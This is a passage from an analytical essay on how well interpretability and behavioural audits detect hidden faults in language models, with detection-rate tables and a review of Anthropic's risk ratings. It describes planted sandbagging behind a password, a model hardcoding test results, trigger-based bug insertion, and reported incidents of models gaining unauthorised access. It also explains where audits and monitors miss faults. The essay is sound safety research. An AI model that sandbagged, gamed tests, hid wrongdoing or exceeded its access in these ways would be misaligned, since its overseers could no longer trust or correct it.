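With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. These tools used another AI to write many varied prompts, for example to make the model continue a raw text or write the user's next message, and did not examine the model's internals.

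Interpretability tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the success rate averaged 46.9% across five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar split for a method that compares a model with a reference version. The method improved substantially on earlier methods for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for models trained on conversations.

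SAEs made little difference overall, with some exceptions. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, because the latents pointed it towards AI policy. With each of two prompt-writing tools, it identified the fault in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed latents related to the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In survey terms, the fault was in the sampling frame and the agent reached it, but misinterpreted what it found.

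Detection rates also differ greatly between faults, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Repeating an audit is a poor way to find a fault that the method usually misses. If a developer expects these two faults equally often and runs five independent audits, the average detection probability of 60% implies that all five would miss the fault only 1% of the time. With the actual rates, all five would miss it about 11% of the time, and the missed fault would nearly always be deference.

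The table shows what a clean result would do to a 5% risk at each of these rates, if natural faults were as easy to find as planted ones and there were no false alarms:

| Test | Detection rate | Risk after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, four human teams | 75% | 1.3% |
| Auditing game, pooled agents | 42% | 3.0% |
| Auditing game, one agent | 13% | 4.4% |
| Auditing game, NLA but no training data | 12–15% | 4.3–4.4% |
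| Auditing game, neither NLA nor training data | under 3% | 4.9–5.0% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 2.2% |
| AuditBench, chat alone | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| AuditBench, average over tools on the hardest group | 22% | 3.9% |

None of these rates would bring the risk below 1%, which requires a detection probability of 81%. Lowering the risk to 0.1% requires 98%, and auditors would have to find about 156 planted faults in a row to show such a rate with 95% confidence.

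### Tests that include sound models

We can't estimate the false-alarm rate $a$ from AuditBench, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always names ten candidates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included models that didn't sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in a game about sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

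The auditing team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors that read a concept from the activations. They flagged all three sound models and one of the two sandbaggers. The other sandbagger was the only model they did not flag, so relying on a clean verdict in this game would have been worse than having no verdict. The probes did detect deception in one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

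In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that one auditing team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too small a sample to estimate detection rates.

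Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a better result with the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two sound ones. But the three models had not been trained to hide what they did. The samples are also small, so three detections out of three are compatible with a detection probability as low as 37%, and no false alarms on two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

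### Are planted faults like natural ones?

All these rates describe faults that researchers thought of and knew how to train into a model. Using them for natural faults repeats the selection problem, because planted faults may not be representative of natural ones, just as the examined features may not be representative of the rest. If natural faults are harder to find, the true $d$ is lower and a clean audit is weaker evidence that the model has no fault.

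*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the method of planting matters. The researchers trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

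Success varied widely between versions of the same quirk, and the ranking of the seven methods changed from one quirk to another. The most realistic method altered part of the model's original training data, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. This method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. The researchers also used these models as teachers, training student models on their outputs. The oracle identified the quirk in students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models of the same architecture that had learned it by one of the seven methods. When the teacher had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers, the rate for students was only 5.6%. At that rate, an audit that finds no quirk lowers the probability that one is present from 5% to 4.7%.

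Most of these tests also let the tool compare the model with a copy from before the quirk was planted. Developers of a new model often have no such copy, and the tools generally did worse without one.

Planted faults may be easy to detect because the training that installs them is narrow. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. Auditors can find the word by looking for concepts that are active inside the model but appear nowhere in the conversation. A fault that was not planted may leave no such concept to find. When Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, it misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, it did so in 1 of 30. The original names were visible in the prompt,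 but auditors would still need to learn that they caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such natural behaviours and tested whether interpretability tools help explain them. An agent read a conversation and estimated the probability that a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE did not improve its estimates on either model they studied. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a link.

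This is a warning about the planted-fault results, but it doesn't give the probability of detecting a natural fault. The agent already knew which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor has to find it. The behaviours were also ones that a change to the prompt could switch on or off, and the researchers note that the tools matter most where no such test exists.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault often damages the rest of the model. Across 19 models from the lottery study, a tool that translates activations into likely next words revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool may therefore miss a planted fault partly because planting it damaged the model. But in their own models with planted medical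 biases, racial bias showed more clearly when the model had kept its medical accuracy, while gender bias showed less clearly when the model had kept its ability to chat. It is therefore unclear whether planted faults generally make an audit look better or worse than it is.

Planted faults closely resemble sabotage, because a saboteur would probably also train the behaviour into the model directly, as Taylor and colleagues note about their sandbaggers. Detection rates from planted faults are therefore more relevant to sabotage than to a goal that emerges by accident over months of ordinary training.

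### Better test faults

Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each fault in many ways and including students of other models as hard cases. Auditors can then report a detection rate for each method of planting. On AuditBench, the detection rate averaged across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. If nine tenths of natural faults resembled the hardest group and the rest the easiest, the detection probability would be 25%. Nobody knows the real mix, so the cautious choice is the lowest rate. Even that rate is too high if natural faults are harder to find than anything researchers have planted.

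Wang and colleagues suggest making each test model more natural by averaging its weights with those of the original model. In one example, moving the weights a fifth of the way back to the original did not weaken the planted bias, and the model recovered some of its medical accuracy and its usual style of reasoning.

Auditors can also test their methods on natural faults that someone discovered by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A developer who keeps a copy of such a version can give it to auditors who have not heard of the problem. This case would be a biased test of NLAs, because an NLA helped to find the cause. It also needs a baseline, because Karvonen and colleagues found that,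 given only a description of the behaviour, Claude Opus could guess each of the four causes that the NLA researchers had published.

Faults found only after release are a skewed sample, because the audit missed all of them. To estimate the audit's detection probability, developers also have to count the faults it caught. If an audit found 8 faults before release and users later found 12 more, it caught 8 of the 20 known faults, or 40%. That figure will fall if more faults are found later, and it excludes any that remain undiscovered.

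## Can a partial audit support a safety claim?

At the detection rates measured so far, much of the original risk usually remains after a clean audit. Researchers disagree about how strong such evidence is and what developers may conclude from it.

### The dispute over partial evidence

When Templeton and colleagues published their latents for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, critics replied that the examples came from where good results were easiest to find. The researchers had looked for striking latents and shown what those could do. They had not started with a fixed list of changes to make to the model and tested whether SAEs made those changes better than other methods did. Examples chosen because they are striking can prove that a tool sometimes works, but not how often it does.

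Later tests met much of this demand. In AuditBench and the replayed auditing game, researchers chose the faults in advance and ran agents without the tools for comparison. SAEs made little difference in either test, but natural language autoencoders helped agents that had no access to the training data. The critics were therefore largely right about SAEs as auditing tools, but less so about internal tools in general.

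Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more hopeful in an April 2025 essay. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, and compared the goal to a brain scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Such a test is attractive because it wouldn't depend on how the model behaves while people are watching. But a doctor can rule out a large tumour from a scan because the scan covers the whole head and the doctor knows how small a tumour it can show. Audits of language models don't yet cover the whole model, and auditors don't yet know how small a problem they can detect.

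Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued soon afterwards that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools leave errors and unexplained parts, so failing to find deception doesn't show that it is absent. He still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence, since an imperfect check can catch some of what behavioural tests miss. Later that year his team gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering models in favour of work it could test on concrete tasks.

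*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is more concerned with how researchers report their findings than with how good the tools are. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity related to emotions because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example with BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. Some of the model's activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive, across 300 sentences from film reviews.

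The paper recommends that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. They can run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, a copy with one block of layers reset, or a version saved partway through training. If an auditor finds a "deception" latent in both the trained model and the random copy, they have learned little about the trained model from it.

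These comparisons protect against false alarms, but the danger in a clean audit is a missed hazard, and some corrections for false alarms make misses more likely. Suppose auditors test each of a million latents for a link with deception. At the usual 5% level, about 50,000 unrelated latents pass by chance. The strictest common correction divides the 5% by a million. A linked latent with a signal three standard errors strong passes the ordinary test 85% of the time but the corrected one less than 1% of the time. Auditors can avoid these extra misses by keeping every latent that passes the ordinary test and retesting it on ten times as much new text, where the same signal would be about nine standard errors strong.

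The paper also warns against measuring one thing and making a claim about another. Its example is a researcher who shows that a simple probe can read a concept from the activations, then reports that the network computes the concept. Auditors make the same mistake if they report that the model is safe after finding no hazard among the features they examined.

### What each kind of claim needs

A partial audit can support a claim about how common hazards are, without any behavioural tests, if some of the features were chosen at random and the reviewers could judge them. Behavioural monitoring produces the same kind of figure for conduct. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules to get around technical obstacles. Monitoring found the model also being dishonest about this, or trying to make it harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000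 completions.

That figure covers only the cases that the monitoring detected. If it detected half of them, the limit would be one in 250,000. Auditors could look for the missed cases by examining the activations behind randomly chosen, unflagged completions, but only about one completion in 500,000 would be a missed case, so they would need about 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of including even one. Planting cases and counting how many the monitoring detects is more practical.

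A clean partial audit can't prove that no hazard exists, but developers can sometimes settle for a narrower claim, that no hazard is pervasive. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which misaligned computations influence most of what the model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which may appear only on narrow, rare inputs. Let $c$ be the share of inputs that set off such computations, and $s$ the chance that an instrument recognises them when they occur. If each input gives the instrument a fresh chance, the probability that $n$ random inputs reveal the problem is

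$$1 - (1 - c\,s)^n$$

If 30% of inputs set off the computations and the instrument detects them only a tenth of the time, a test of 100 inputs has a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If only one input in a million sets them off, the chance is 0.001%.

This is one of the best arguments for adding internal analysis to behavioural tests. A coherently misaligned model might behave well in most situations while its misaligned computations continue, so behavioural tests could have an $s$ close to zero where an internal instrument would have a higher one. But if the instrument can't represent the relevant concept at all, its $s$ is zero on every input, so running it on more inputs won't help.

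An audit that rules out only pervasive hazards may miss the most dangerous ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a chance to gain a lot. Such situations could be almost absent from an audit but arise when the stakes are highest.

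For claims about effect, nobody has a useful worst-case bound for a full language model. Auditors can still change the features they have found, measure what happens, and use the result to check a behavioural test. Anthropic did this in April for Mythos Preview, whose behavioural results would have meant little if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Anthropic suppressed internal directions for evaluation awareness and reran many of the tests. The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

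This is fair evidence that the good results did not depend heavily on those directions, but the model might represent awareness in some other way that the researchers did not suppress. Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal misalignment hidden in this way, and it did not use the method in its most realistic tests.

### When every method misses the same fault

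Nanda's case for several layers of defence depends on the layers missing different faults. Let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that two methods find a particular fault, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ over all faults. If the methods work independently on each fault, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = (1-\bar a)(1-\bar b) + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The covariance is positive when the same faults are hard to detect with either method, and the two methods together then miss a larger share of faults than the product of their separate miss rates. The same is true of two searches for the same features.

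Suppose a developer uses five methods that each find 60% of faults. If their misses are independent, all five miss a fault about 1% of the time, and five clean results lower a 5% risk of a fault to about 0.05%. Now suppose a fifth of all faults cannot be detected by any of the methods. Each method can still find 60% of faults overall by finding 75% of the detectable ones, so testing the methods one at a time would not reveal the difference. But together they miss about 20% of faults, and five clean results lower the risk only to about 1%. Adding more methods with the same blind spot would hardly lower it further.

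Behavioural and internal tests that use the same prompts share a blind spot. If none of the prompts contains a secret trigger, the model's answers look normal, and its activations probably do too. The two methods are even less independent when behaviour determines which activations are examined, as in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 audit.

Using related models as auditors can have the same effect. Claude models did much of the grading and monitoring for Mythos Preview, and might have overlooked the same things or even cooperated to hide them. To check, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority at random, by text search or in other ways that did not depend on a model's scores, and did not find many important problems that the models had missed. This reduces concern about the graders, but people reading the same transcripts could still miss a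 hazard that left no sign in the text.

Methods used at different stages can sometimes detect faults that others miss. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not detect the model, but the company's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data used to create it. However, monitoring during use can detect a fault only after it affects the model's behaviour, so it can't support a safety claim made before release.

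Arguments that share an assumption can fail together. Anthropic's August assessment relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning or acting without leaving evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Three independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing would all fail one time in a thousand. If all three instead rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%.

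The evidence for that assumption comes largely from tests in which a model tries to keep a secret or complete a hidden task. A misaligned model might have reason to do badly on them. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on two of the April tests, which surprised Anthropic. The company thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely but could not rule it out. Analysing the model's internals during these tests would be more valuable than running another behavioural test, provided the analysis could recognise an intention to fail.

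### How Anthropic's risk rating changed

Anthropic's repeated assessments of misalignment risk show how much weight one developer has given to internal evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. The summary of the next card, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, first rated the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the document.

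Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several incidents that the company then had to disclose. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately provided internet access. In both cases, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

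Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in its August risk report, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers back to that decision. Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

Internal analyses played only a small part in the earlier rating. The April assessment considered six ways the model could contribute to serious harm and listed reasons to think each unlikely. It rated every reason as weak or moderate, and none was itself an internal analysis. The most common reason was that the model probably lacked the tendency to attempt such harm. This drew on the alignment assessment, which included some internal work, but Anthropic described real use of the model inside the company as its main protection against misleading test results. It took some further reassurance from its internal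 investigations of recent models, which it called "limited". This use of internal analysis is much closer to Nanda's extra layer than to Amodei's brain scan.

The rating would probably have been the same without the internal analyses, so the revision doesn't show that they failed. It better illustrates the danger of relying on the fact that nobody has noticed a problem. In April, Anthropic reasoned that if its assessment found no further dangerous tendencies, the model either had none, had hidden them, or had not shown them often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. It judged the first explanation much more likely than the other two.

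The summer's incidents show how easily recorded evidence can go unexamined. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered the unauthorised access in its own evaluations only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, so the incidents are stronger evidence of gaps in monitoring than of hidden aims.

Mowshowitz also argues that the overall rating could never have been "very low". Anthropic rates one part of the total risk, the part from deliberately engineered misalignment, as low, and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the overall risk medium, but notes that the ratings have no strict definitions. Without numbers, a reader can't calculate how much an incident or a clean audit should change the ratings.

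### What an audit report would need to state

Other fields have standard lists of what a report must contain. The American Association for Public Opinion Research asks pollsters to disclose the list they sampled from, how well it covers the population, how they chose people and how they weighted the answers. CONSORT, the main guideline for randomised clinical trials, calls for a diagram with the number of people at each stage and the reasons for losses. STARD, for studies of diagnostic tests, also covers how researchers handled unclear results.

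An audit could follow the same pattern. The last column of this table covers the audits of internal activity in Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, as far as the published descriptions allow:

| Item | What an audit report would state | What the two cards disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Model version, layers, dictionary size and activity that the tool can't rebuild | The use of early versions; for Mythos Preview, also the depth of the layer |
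| Selection | The rule at each step, and how many units entered and left | Most of the rules, but no counts |
| Coverage | Shares by number, variance and causal effect, and the prompts used | No overall share examined |
| Failed explanations | How many units reviewers could not explain, and what they did with them | Examples of unreliable explanations, but no count |
| Assumption | How the unexamined part may differ, and what difference would change the conclusion | A warning for Mythos Preview that early versions may differ from the final one |

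How missing answers are counted matters even when there are few of them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and called this a significant issue in how the company presented its evidence. If 19 people in a survey of 20 gave negative answers and one gave none, the true share of positive answers would be either zero or 5%. Reporting 20 negative answers hides the second possibility. Auditors who count a latent that nobody could explain as harmless likewise hide the possibility that it is harmful.

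For the running example, with a random sample added, the central paragraph of a report could read:

> The audit covered one layer of the released model, using a dictionary of 1,000,000 latents that explains 70% of the variance. Reviewers chose 100,000 latents, mostly ones that activate often, and found 20 hazardous. They then examined a random sample of 3,000 from the other 900,000, judged 2,700 harmless and could not explain 300. With 95% confidence, at most about 1,000 of the 900,000 are hazardous if the unexplained latents resemble the explained ones. If every unexplained latent is counted as hazardous, the upper limit is about 98,000. The audit did not cover other layers, the remaining 30% of the variance, or triggers absent from the text that reviewers saw.

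The report should also give the audit's detection rate on planted faults and its false-alarm rate on sound models, because the limits above are calculated as if every judgement were correct.

Developers may object that such detail would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Anthropic removed some passages from its April report for these reasons, but it gave the full text to an internal team and promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the removals were appropriate. A similar arrangement could cover the list of latents that serve as alarms. There is little reason to withhold the number of latents or transcripts that dropped out at each step, which is much less sensitive. Publishing it would also help outsiders who work only from the documents. One example is the Norwegian research centre behind Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos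 5*, which compares how transparent and verifiable several developers' cards are.

Clinical researchers also register their main outcome and planned analysis before they see the results. Auditors could register their concepts, cut-offs and intended claim in advance too. They could still follow up an unexpected latent, as Anthropic's researchers did, but the report would list it separately from the planned search. Readers could then tell whether the auditors had set a cut-off beforehand or changed it after seeing which transcripts it would flag.
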